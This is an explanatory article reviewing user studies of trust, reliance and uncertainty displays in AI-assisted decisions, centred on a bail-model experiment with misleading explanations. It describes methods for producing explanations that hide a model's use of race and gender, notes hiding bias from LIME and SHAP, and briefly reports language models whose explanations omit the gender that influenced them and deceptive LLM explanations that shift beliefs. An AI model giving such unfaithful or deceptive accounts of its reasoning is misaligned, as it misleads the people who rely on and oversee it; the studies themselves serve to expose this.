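# User studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions by Harvard's AI4LIFE group

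## What did the group test, and how can trust in a model be measured?

AI4LIFE is a Harvard research group that works to make machine learning models easier to understand and check. Between 2020 and 2022, its head, Himabindu Lakkaraju, and outside collaborators ran three studies of how people respond to information about a model. In *How Do I Fool You?* (2020), Lakkaraju and the computer scientist Osbert Bastani asked whether a misleading explanation could lead experts to trust a bail model they would otherwise reject. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020; final version 2023), McGrath, Mehta and colleagues asked whether people stay closer to a model's estimate of an apartment's rent when they can see how uncertain the estimate is. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Dylan Slack, Yuxin Chen, Chenhao Tan and Sameer Singh interviewed doctors and policy researchers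 about what they want from explanations.

Studies with human subjects are a small part of the group's work. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has 71 entries under Lakkaraju's name up to early 2026, and nearly all of them propose, attack or analyse algorithms. The entries since 2024 cover subjects such as removing data from trained models and the reasoning of large language models, and only one draws on user research, the journal version of an older interview study. The group also released a user study as a preprint in March 2024, *OpenHEXAI*, in which Ma, Lai and colleagues built open-source software for running experiments on explanations and tried it out on 371 people. Lakkaraju's 2025 CV lists two working papers on how explanations affect decisions, one on the accuracy of experts (with Chiara Farronato) and one on bias (with Paul Hamilton and Sarah Tan).

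### Explaining a black box

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort loan applications into "approve" and "deny". One applicant has a modest income, a middling credit score and a bankruptcy four years ago, and the model outputs "deny". Each of these inputs is called a feature. If the loan officer cannot see or cannot follow how the model combines the features, the model is a black box. Some models are black boxes because the vendor keeps them secret, and others because they have too many parameters for anyone to trace.

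A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the trained model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original application. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, so a large negative score for "bankruptcy" means that a bankruptcy pushes the output towards denial for applicants much like this one. SHAP, the main alternative, starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's features one at a time, records how far each addition moves the prediction, and averages these changes over the possible orders. Its scores add up to the difference between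 this applicant's prediction and the average.

Because the methods calculate different things, they can explain the same denial differently. For a companion study from the group, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the outcome in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, 14 practitioners reported encountering these conflicts in their own work, and 12 of them either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to choose between the explanations.

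Checking each explanation against the model might settle such disputes. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a model itself, gives the same output as the black box. For example, if the bank runs the explanation "deny anyone with a bankruptcy in the past seven years, approve everyone else" on 1,000 old applications and it matches the black box on 900, its fidelity is 90%.

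However, fidelity measures only how often outputs match and ignores the reasons for them. If nearly all the applicants with a bankruptcy also have a low credit score, a rule that mentions only the credit score can match a black box that uses only the bankruptcy. A loan officer who objects to penalising old bankruptcies would see nothing wrong with the rule. The rule would then be a misleading explanation in the sense used in the bail experiment, because it would lead users to judge the model differently than if they saw the model itself.

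### Trust, reliance and agreement

In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship programme that supports her work, Lakkaraju gives a practical reason for showing the loan officer an explanation. Models used for serious decisions will be wrong in a significant number of cases, and the human needs some idea of what the output is based on to know when to overrule them. By that standard, an explanation succeeds when it helps people tell good predictions from bad ones, though many studies measure something else.

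Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a model, so researchers measure it by asking people, typically for a rating from 1 to 5. They measure reliance, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the model, by observing those decisions. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a tired officer may give the model a poor rating and still copy its output. The easiest sign of reliance to collect is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the model's output. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers.

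For example, two loan officers might each review the same ten applications with a model that is wrong on two of them. Officer A overrules the model on only those two. Officer B also overrules it twice, but on two applications where it was right.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Agreement with the model | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
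| Correct decisions | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two officers agreed with the model equally often. Officer A got every decision right, while Officer B would have done better by following the model every time, which would have given eight correct decisions.

A little algebra shows why agreement is blind to this. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right. Following Ma and colleagues, let over-reliance *o* be the share of all cases in which a person adopts a wrong prediction, and under-reliance *u* the share of all cases in which a person rejects a correct one. For yes-or-no decisions,

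agreement = *a* − *u* + *o*

correct decisions = 1 − *u* − *o*

Over-reliance increases agreement with the model and reduces the number of correct decisions. A rise in agreement may therefore mean that people have stopped rejecting good advice or started accepting bad advice. Published studies report over-reliance either as a share of all cases or as a share of the cases in which the model was wrong. Officer B's over-reliance is 20% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

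People can also agree with a model without relying on it. In the OpenHEXAI experiment, a control group judged loan applicants without seeing the model's predictions. Scored by the formula above, these people "over-relied" on the model in 19.2% of cases because they happened to make the same mistakes. The figure was 23.4% among people who did see the predictions, so the model's influence accounts for only about four points. To isolate reliance, an experimenter needs such a control group or must ask for each person's own answer before revealing the model's.

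The group's three studies used measures from different points on this scale. The bail experiment measured trust, and the interviews recorded preferences. McGrath and colleagues chose to measure agreement in the rent experiment so that they could separate the effect of displayed uncertainty from the effect of the model's quality.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Earlier experiments had often found that people decide better when a model's recommendation comes with an explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in the experiments they reviewed, the model alone did better than either the person alone or the person and model together. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the model more often will raise their scores, whether or not they have understood the explanation.

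Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good: judging whether a beer or book review was positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The review models were right on 84% of the 50 examples, while unaided people in pilot tests were right on 87% for beer and 85% for books. On the LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people scored 67%. The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers, paid bonuses for accuracy and analysed about 100 workers in each condition. The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument that the researchers had prepared from a textbook.

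With the confidence figure alone, people judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, more than either the model or unaided participants. With highlighted words added, they scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence figure on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the model's preferred answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which the overall average did not show.

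Book reviews were an exception, because people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most readers could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to discount the model. Their main conclusion, that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct, therefore fits the other two tasks better than this one. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found support for that conclusion among people with relevant training. In 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, explanations helped when the algorithm was right and did harm when it was wrong. Two versions of the paper give different effect sizes. One of them, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.6.

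Asking people what they think can be misleading, just as measuring agreement can. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two common evaluation methods in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. One relies on ratings of trust and preference. The other uses a proxy task, in which participants predict the model's output instead of making their own decision.

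Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and gave two types of explanation. "Inductive" explanations showed four similar meals and left the viewer to work out the pattern, while "deductive" ones listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, and they trusted it slightly more with inductive explanations (3.55 against 3.40 out of 5). In the real task, people judged the meals themselves, and the 65 who saw explanations trusted the AI more with deductive ones (3.68 against 3.44). Yet when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer only 48% of the time with deductive explanations, compared with 63% with inductive ones.

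Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and obtained the same main results. They argue that a proxy task forces people to study the AI's explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim it. Explanations also raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74%, but the objection from Bansal and colleagues applies to that gain. Unaided participants scored only 46%, far below the AI, so following it more often was bound to help.

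The group's own OpenHEXAI experiment gives similar reason for caution. Its loan task used records of German credit applicants and a model that was right 67.5% of the time. About 30 people saw each kind of explanation, and each person made 20 decisions. Besides LIME and SHAP, Ma and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, two methods that score features by how sharply the model's output changes as each feature changes.

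| Shown to participants | Trust rating (1 to 5) | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.27 | 62.4% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| With LIME | 3.57 | 60.2% | 26.9% | 12.9% |
| With SHAP | 3.42 | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| With SmoothGrad | 3.53 | 55.2% | 29.0% | 15.8% |
| With Integrated Gradients | 2.90 | 73.7% | 16.8% | 9.5% |

People made the least accurate decisions with the two explanation types that had the highest trust ratings. The figures also imply that people agreed with the model about equally often under SHAP and SmoothGrad, in roughly 83% and 81% of cases, although their accuracy differed by 20 points, as in the example of Officers A and B.

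The study should be repeated with more people before anyone uses these numbers to rank the methods. Most of the differences in trust are small for groups of 30. The published margin of error on accuracy, about two points, matches what you get by treating the roughly 600 decisions in each group as independent. But each person made 20 of them, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. It is also odd that the SHAP group beat the model by eight points while spending under four seconds on each applicant. On a second dataset, about criminal defendants, the SmoothGrad group again had the lowest accuracy, and this time it also had the highest trust rating. But accuracy on that dataset ranged only from 53% to 58%, and the type of help people received made no significant difference.

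## Can an accurate explanation win trust for a model that experts reject?

A court considering buying a bail model will often see only an explanation of it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to show that such an explanation could match the model's outputs almost perfectly and still win approval for a model that people with legal training would reject. They worked out mathematically when this can happen, wrote an algorithm that produces such explanations, and tested them on law students.

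### When a misleading explanation exists

The theory assumes that people judge a model by the features it uses. Desired features are those a user expects the model to consider, prohibited features are those the user expects it to leave out, and ambivalent features are those the user doesn't mind either way. For bail decisions, missed court dates might be desired and race prohibited. An explanation is "acceptable" if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The theory predicts that a user will trust the model if the explanation is acceptable and its fidelity is high enough.

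Lakkaraju and Bastani counted an explanation as misleading if users who saw it reached a different verdict on the model than people who read the model's actual rules. Their definition also covers an explanation that makes people distrust a good model, but the study did not examine that case.

Theorem 3.1 covers the simplest situation, in which one desired feature, x₁, and one prohibited feature, x₂, always have the same value. The model outputs 1 whenever x₂ is zero or more, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever x₁ is zero or more. Their outputs always match, so the explanation has a fidelity of 100% even though it names the wrong feature. According to the theory, a user would accept the explanation but reject the model on seeing its rule.

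Real features rarely match this well, and Theorem 3.2 allows for some slippage. Write L(F, G) for the share of cases in which F and G give different outputs, so that the fidelity of an explanation E of a black box B is 1 − L(E, B). The theorem involves two models and three explanations:

- B is the black box, which uses prohibited features. E is the best explanation of B, with no restriction on features.
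- B₊ is the best acceptable model, which uses the desired features and avoids the prohibited ones. Its distance from the black box is ε_R = L(B₊, B).
- E′ is the best explanation of B₊ with no restriction on features, and E₊ is the best acceptable explanation of B₊. The cost of the restriction is ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊), which cannot be negative.

Someone who wanted to mislead the court would present E₊ as an explanation of B. To find out how often E₊ and B can disagree, we need one fact: if two models give different outputs for a defendant, any third model must differ from at least one of them. Therefore L(F, G) ≤ L(F, H) + L(H, G) for any F, G and H. The bound follows in four steps:

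1. L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R, taking B₊ as the third model.
2. L(E₊, B₊) = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A, by the definition of ε_A.
3. L(E′, B₊) ≤ L(E, B₊), because E′ is the best explanation of B₊.
4. L(E, B₊) ≤ L(E, B) + ε_R, taking B as the third model.

Together these give

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Suppose that the best explanation differs from the black box in 2% of cases, the best acceptable model differs from it in 3%, and the restriction on the explanation costs another 1%. Then 0.02 + 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.09, so the misleading explanation has a fidelity of at least 91%. A user who tolerates a 10% error would accept it. (Both versions of the paper print the two terms of ε_A in the opposite order, and the printed proof chains its inequalities in the wrong direction, but the bound is correct.)

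The most important factor is ε_R, which is small when the other features carry nearly the same information as the prohibited ones. A misleading explanation may therefore be easier to construct for a dataset with many details about housing, work and family than for one with few.

### Building the explanation

To produce such explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method that Lakkaraju and three other researchers had published in 2019. MUSE describes a black box using a two-level decision set, a list of "if–then" rules inside broader "if" conditions. The outer conditions divide the cases into groups, and the inner rules give the output within each group. In the bail study's misleading explanation, one group is defendants whose current offence is a felony. One rule in that group labels them "risky" if they have missed a court date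 before and have at least one prior arrest. If several rules fit the same person, the most accurate one applies.

MUSE first collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. It then searches for a set of rules with a high overall score. Lakkaraju and Bastani define the score to reward fidelity and the number of cases the rules cover, and to penalise long conditions, overlapping rules, and features that appear in both the outer and inner conditions. They also limit the number of rules, their length and the number of groups. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so MUSE uses local search to find an approximate solution.

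The researchers altered the method by removing every candidate condition that contained a prohibited feature and adding a reward for each desired feature that appeared in at least one rule. Repeating a desired feature adds no further reward, and these diminishing returns allow the search to keep its worst-case guarantee. Fidelity still counts towards the score, so the altered method looks for an accurate description that omits the prohibited features.

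### The bail experiment

The data covered about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. Defendants counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. In a first survey, the students marked which features a model should use and which it should omit. Race and gender topped the list of features to omit, while prior time in jail and prior failure to appear in court topped the list of relevant ones.

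The researchers then built a model that went against these preferences. It used race and gender and ignored both jail and court history. One rule, for example, labelled African American men who did not pay rent as risky, while defendants of other races faced different rules. The model was right for 83.28% of the defendants held back from training. The researchers built it with their version of MUSE, using real outcomes in place of a black box's outputs, so this "black box" was a readable list of rules. They could therefore show the model itself to some of the students and see how many would accept it.

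Forty-one students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. A short introduction described the rules as produced by "state-of-the-art ML" for a black box designed to assist judges. The students then answered yes or no to the question "Based on this explanation, would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes.

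| Shown to students | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Trusted the model | Likely count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Explanation with jail and court history only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 |

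The students also explained their answers, mainly by citing whether race or gender appeared in the rules. Most of those who said yes had no particular reason to object, because the rules they read included neither feature.

### How strong is the result?

Lakkaraju and Bastani report neither group sizes nor significance tests, so the counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages. The counts fit the paper's headline claim that the best explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, because 8/9 divided by 1/11 is 9.8. But they add up to 40, leaving one participant unaccounted for.

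Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.001 on these counts for the difference in trust between the model's own rules and the explanation that showed only jail and court history. With the groups pooled, 15 of the 19 students who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who saw them mentioned (p ≈ 0.00001). Hiding race and gender clearly affected trust, but the size of the effect is much less certain. If one more student had trusted the model after reading its own rules, the 9.8 would have fallen to 4.9.

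The experiment does not establish that adding desired features helped. The difference between 88% and 70% is only one or two students, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.58. The theory also classes an explanation without the desired features as unacceptable and so predicts that users will not trust the model, yet 70% did. A simpler account, in which people trust the model unless its explanation includes race or gender, fits the answers at least as well.

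The fidelity figures are also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the model labelled people risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani argue that explanations without race and gender can match the model because other features stand in for the missing ones. But both rule lists they print default to "not risky" when no rule applies. If the model labelled 95% of defendants "not risky", an explanation that gave everyone that label would have 95% fidelity without reconstructing anyone's race.

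The participants were students. Engineers, or judges and court officials with years of experience in bail hearings, might react differently. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found that people with and without a background in AI interpreted the same explanations differently, although both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers. The law students had also taken the survey on which features to omit, which may have made them more alert to race and gender than people who had not taken it.

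All the evidence comes from one model, which the researchers designed to be objectionable, and one yes/no question. The students made no bail decisions, so the study measured trust and not reliance. But the question resembles the decision a purchasing committee faces, and a committee may never see the individual cases.

Other explanations besides rule lists can also be manipulated. In the same year, Lakkaraju and different co-authors showed that someone could hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by having the model give unbiased predictions on the artificial inputs those methods use to probe it.

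### Two proposed remedies

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting users explore several explanations instead of giving them one. With MUSE, a judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get rules grouped by race. The researchers tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main test. One of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, close to the 9.1% among students who read its actual rules.

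Six people are too few to settle much, since a 95% confidence interval for one in six runs from under 1% to about 64%. The paper also does not report assigning these six at random, so they may have differed from the others. If the result does hold, it is probably because the interactive tool could show race and gender again, which had already been enough to put students off in the main test. The remedy therefore depends on the user asking the right question and the vendor supplying a tool that will answer it.

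They also suggest using causal explanations, though they did not test this. These explanations describe how the output changes when one feature is changed and the rest are held fixed. In the example from Theorem 3.1, changing x₁ alone would not affect the output, but changing x₂ alone could flip it, which would reveal the model's use of the prohibited feature. An auditor with access to the bail model could do much the same by changing a defendant's recorded race and rerunning the model.

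### Later experiments

The closest later test of the bail result supports it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates, slightly worse than predicting that everyone passes (94.8%). Eighty-three people recruited online reviewed eight candidates each. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on where the model came from. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

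People who saw the most material agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 among people who saw the least. Nobody fully identified the rule. Because no group was shown it, the experiment lacks the baseline that makes the bail study persuasive. Still, it shows that a designer can raise trust by burying race and gender among irrelevant details, as well as by removing them from view.

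A larger study found a much weaker effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of surveys with 818 people about models that recommended loans. In one comparison, two groups of about 75 people saw the same biased model through different displays. The group whose display added complexity, which tended to obscure the bias, trusted the model more by 0.2 standard deviations and perceived slightly less bias. The reported p-value is below 0.001, which is surprisingly low for so small a difference between groups of this size, probably because the analysis treated each person's ratings of seven loan applicants as independent. The effect may have been so much smaller because both displays listed the applicant's sex, which the bail explanations omitted.

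Language models can leave an objectionable factor out of their explanations without anyone designing them to. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a case where Anthropic's Claude was influenced by the genders of the people in a question but never mentioned gender in its explanations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias and also left gender out. This resembles the bail explanation, but here nobody asked people whether they trusted the model.

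Experiments that measure people's reactions to language models have mostly used wrong answers, not objectionable reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people each rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements, then revise their ratings after seeing an AI's assessment. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations or wrong true-or-false labels alone did, but they were less effective when their logic was invalid. This supports the broader idea that a plausible explanation can persuade people to accept something they should reject, but the study did not test whether hiding a prohibited feature has that effect.

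*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives more mixed evidence on written arguments for an AI's answer than its summary suggests. People judged AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and maths problems, with 25 people in each condition. Compared with no explanation, a one-sided argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers to 46.9%. Each condition had about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so both changes in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

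Finding out whether the AI was right seems to protect people better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the always-right one. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time. Courts get such feedback slowly, and they never learn whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned for trial. Even complete feedback would show only whether the predictions were right, and a model that uses race can still predict well.

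## Does showing a model's uncertainty make people more careful?

Feedback on a model's predictions may come years late, but many models can estimate the uncertainty of each prediction when they make it. These estimates are often easier to obtain than a faithful explanation, which is why McGrath and colleagues chose to study them. In the rent experiment, showing people the model's uncertainty brought their estimates slightly closer to the model's, rather than making them warier of it. Later experiments have found effects in both directions.

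### The rent experiment

A point prediction is a single number, such as a rent of $2,405 a month. A posterior predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible rent. Participants saw this distribution drawn as a curve, with a dotted line at the mean, which was also the model's prediction.

The model was a linear regression that McGrath and colleagues fitted to 75 apartment listings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to estimate rent from floor area and number of bedrooms. The researchers drew the curves by hand instead of deriving them from the regression, so that they could vary the shape and width while keeping the prediction for each apartment the same. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five displays, which the participant saw throughout.

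| Shown with the prediction | Standard deviation | Participants | Of whom with a strong machine learning background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 40 | 15 |
| Narrow normal curve | $80 | 37 | 9 |
| Wide normal curve | $250 | 36 | 9 |
| Right-skewed curve | $250 | 38 | 11 |
| Two-peaked (bimodal) curve | $250 | 39 | 8 |

About two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so the true rent would usually be within $80 of the prediction under the narrow curve and within $250 under the wide one. The skewed curve had a long tail of high rents. The bimodal curve had two peaks, and the prediction fell between them, where the probability was very low.

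Every participant first read a tutorial on the four curves and practised on three apartments, learning the true rent of each. The model's prediction was $84 too high for one, $40 too low for another and $510 too high for the third. Participants then moved on to seven test apartments, without feedback. For each one, they saw the floor area, the number of bedrooms and whether the apartment was large or small for that number, and estimated the rent. They then saw the model's prediction, with or without a curve, and gave a second estimate.

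McGrath and colleagues calculated three distances from these answers. For example, one participant guessed $1,500 for a small one-bedroom apartment, saw the model's prediction of $2,105 and revised the guess to $2,000 (typed as $200, which the researchers treated as a slip). The initial disagreement was $605, the update was $500 and the final disagreement was $105.

Of the 190 participants, 95 took part in the summer of 2020, and most of these were students and researchers at several universities. The other 95 joined through Prolific, an online recruitment platform, in April 2023.

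### A small shift towards the model

People who saw any of the curves made final estimates that were, on average, $49 closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.0042). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly $16 to $82. The $49 difference is about 2% of the rent for the one-bedroom apartment above.

The narrow curve brought people closest, but the difference across all five conditions was only marginally significant (p = 0.0690), so the data do not establish that one curve moved people more than another. The size of the update did not differ significantly either (p = 0.1969), perhaps because the first estimates varied so much. The share of the gap that each person closed (83% in the example above) might have been a more sensitive measure. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes this "weight of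 advice" as a usual measure for numerical estimates, but McGrath and colleagues do not report it.

There are two reasons to treat the $49 figure with some caution. First, the 2020 preprint, which covers only the first wave, does not include the comparison of any curve with none. Second, its five-way comparison had a p-value of 0.0715, which barely changed when the sample doubled. If the second wave had shown the same differences at the same strength, the p-value should have fallen to about 0.002, so the effect was probably weaker or less consistent among the new participants.

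The comparison group had also read the tutorial, which explained that the model might provide a graph of its uncertainty. When they saw no graph, they may have trusted the predictions less than they would have if they had never heard of one. Part of the $49 difference could then come from the missing graph rather than from what the graphs showed the other group.

The researchers also compared people with different kinds of expertise. People who had lived in or near Cambridge made initial estimates closer to the model's (p = 0.0002) and changed them less (p < 0.0001). Their final estimates were about as close to the model's as everyone else's (p = 0.3541). These groups largely overlap with the two waves of participants, since 67 of the 69 people who had lived there were in the first wave and 93 of the 121 others came from Prolific. But McGrath and colleagues had already found the same pattern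 within the first wave, so recruitment can't fully explain it.

Among the 52 people with a strong background in machine learning, the type of display did affect the final disagreement (p = 0.0112), and they made their largest updates with the narrow curve. Other participants showed no clear pattern. Perhaps the experts were familiar with normal distributions and knew that a narrow one signals confidence. But only nine of them saw that curve, and McGrath and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from groups this small.

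The relationship between stated trust and behaviour changed between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, people who trusted the model more made larger updates, though this link was only marginally significant (p = 0.079), and they did not end up closer to the model's prediction. In the final version, they did end up closer (p = 0.0113), but the link with update size was not significant (p = 0.1603). The researchers had also merged some of the rating categories between versions. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence about how stated trust translates into reliance.

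### What would a careful person have done?

Moving towards the model is not a mistake in itself, because agreement is different from appropriate reliance. Suppose that your own estimates have an error with a standard deviation of $250, that the model's errors are independent of yours, and that neither of you tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by its precision, the inverse of its squared standard deviation. The share of the gap you should close is then

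*w* = σ²(own) / [σ²(own) + σ²(model)]

For the narrow curve, this is 250² / (250² + 80²), or about 91%. For the wide curve it is 50%.

People who saw no curve could judge the model only by the practice apartments. The model's three errors there have a root mean square of about $299, which gives 41% in the formula, so even the wide curve could reasonably have raised someone's confidence in the model. These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody measured the participants' own errors in this way and three apartments are too few to estimate a model's accuracy well.

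The practice round also gave people a reason to doubt the narrow curve. An error of $510 is more than six of the curve's standard deviations, which a normal distribution would produce less than once in a billion cases. A careful participant might have concluded that the curve understated the model's errors, yet the group that saw it finished closest to the model.

With the bimodal curve, the midpoint between the two peaks gives the smallest expected error, even though the curve marks that rent as unlikely. Suppose a rent is equally likely to be $3,000 or $3,500. A guess of $3,250 will be off by $250, while a guess of $3,000 will be off by either nothing or $500, which also averages $250. The midpoint becomes the better guess when the two peaks have some spread, as they did here. Someone with a good reason to favour one peak should move towards it, but the experiment would count this as disagreement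 with the model.

The skewed curve raises a similar problem. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended on how far their guesses were, on average, from the true rent. The median is the guess that minimises this distance. On a right-skewed curve, the median lies below the mean, so a person who used the curve perfectly would still have disagreed with the prediction.

The study couldn't measure whether the curves improved people's judgement, because the seven test apartments were hypothetical and had no true rents. The researchers awarded the $30 bonuses by treating the model's predictions as the true prices, without telling participants, so the money went to the people whose estimates were closest to the model's. The curves' widths were also unrelated to the model's accuracy, and each person saw only one kind of curve. Participants therefore couldn't use the curves to decide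 which apartments to trust the model on, which is the main practical reason for showing uncertainty.

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues concluded that curves like these could effectively persuade people to agree with a model. The final version instead describes them as potentially useful aids to be used with caution, taking into account the type of distribution and the user's expertise. The revised wording is closer to what the evidence supports, although the experiment does not show that the curves were useful either.

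### Why might uncertainty reduce reliance?

The preprint helped prompt a test in Germany that gave a different result. In *Should I Follow this Model?* (2021), Leffrang and Müller analysed 79 first-year students' forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. The students saw a graph of past numbers, made their forecasts, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. The model's forecast appeared as a single line, as a line with a shaded 95% interval, or as an "ensemble" of 20 possible futures drawn as separate lines. Each student saw all three formats.

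Leffrang and Müller had expected both displays of uncertainty to make people follow the model more. The shaded interval made no clear difference, though a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. With the ensemble, students' final forecasts were roughly 45% further from the model's than with the single line. This probably made their forecasts somewhat less accurate, because the model's median error was 10.9, compared with 17.7 for the students' first forecasts.

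Leffrang and Müller suggest that people looked at the middle of the shaded interval and ignored its width, whereas the separate lines made the uncertainty hard to miss. Research on advice has found that people discount an adviser who seems unsure. But the researchers acknowledge that the tangle of lines may have just confused the students. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts* (Leffrang and Müller, 2025), a follow-up with 239 participants, emphasised the benefits of interval plots.

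In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) asked 240 people to estimate health insurance costs in two stages, a task much closer to the rent experiment. Here too, people relied less on the model when they saw its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. The reduction was greater when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. People still rated the system as slightly more useful when it displayed either kind of uncertainty.

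These results may conflict less than they seem to. People should rely on a model more if the display shows a smaller error than they had assumed, and less if it shows a larger one. Participants in the rent experiment had just seen the model miss by $510, so a standard deviation of $250 might have reassured them. The students in Germany might have assumed that a single line was fairly accurate until they saw 20 lines spreading apart. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people how far off they expect a model to be before showing them its uncertainty, which neither McGrath and colleagues nor Leffrang and Müller did in their first experiments.

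### When does uncertainty improve decisions?

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy directly. Its 445 participants judged whether people in real datasets had a high income, were good credit risks or would pass a course. One group worked alone, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its probability. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned the correct answer after each one.

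The third group made slightly more accurate decisions than the second, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Their confidence also tracked their accuracy better. Seven of the 148 people in this group beat the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only predictions. In a second experiment, 600 people did about equally well with four displays, including some that showed a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

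Marusich and colleagues attribute the benefit to good calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and ran the model on every copy to get a range of probabilities. They compared these probabilities with the known answer using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. A score of about 0.25 separated the model's correct predictions from its mistakes almost perfectly.

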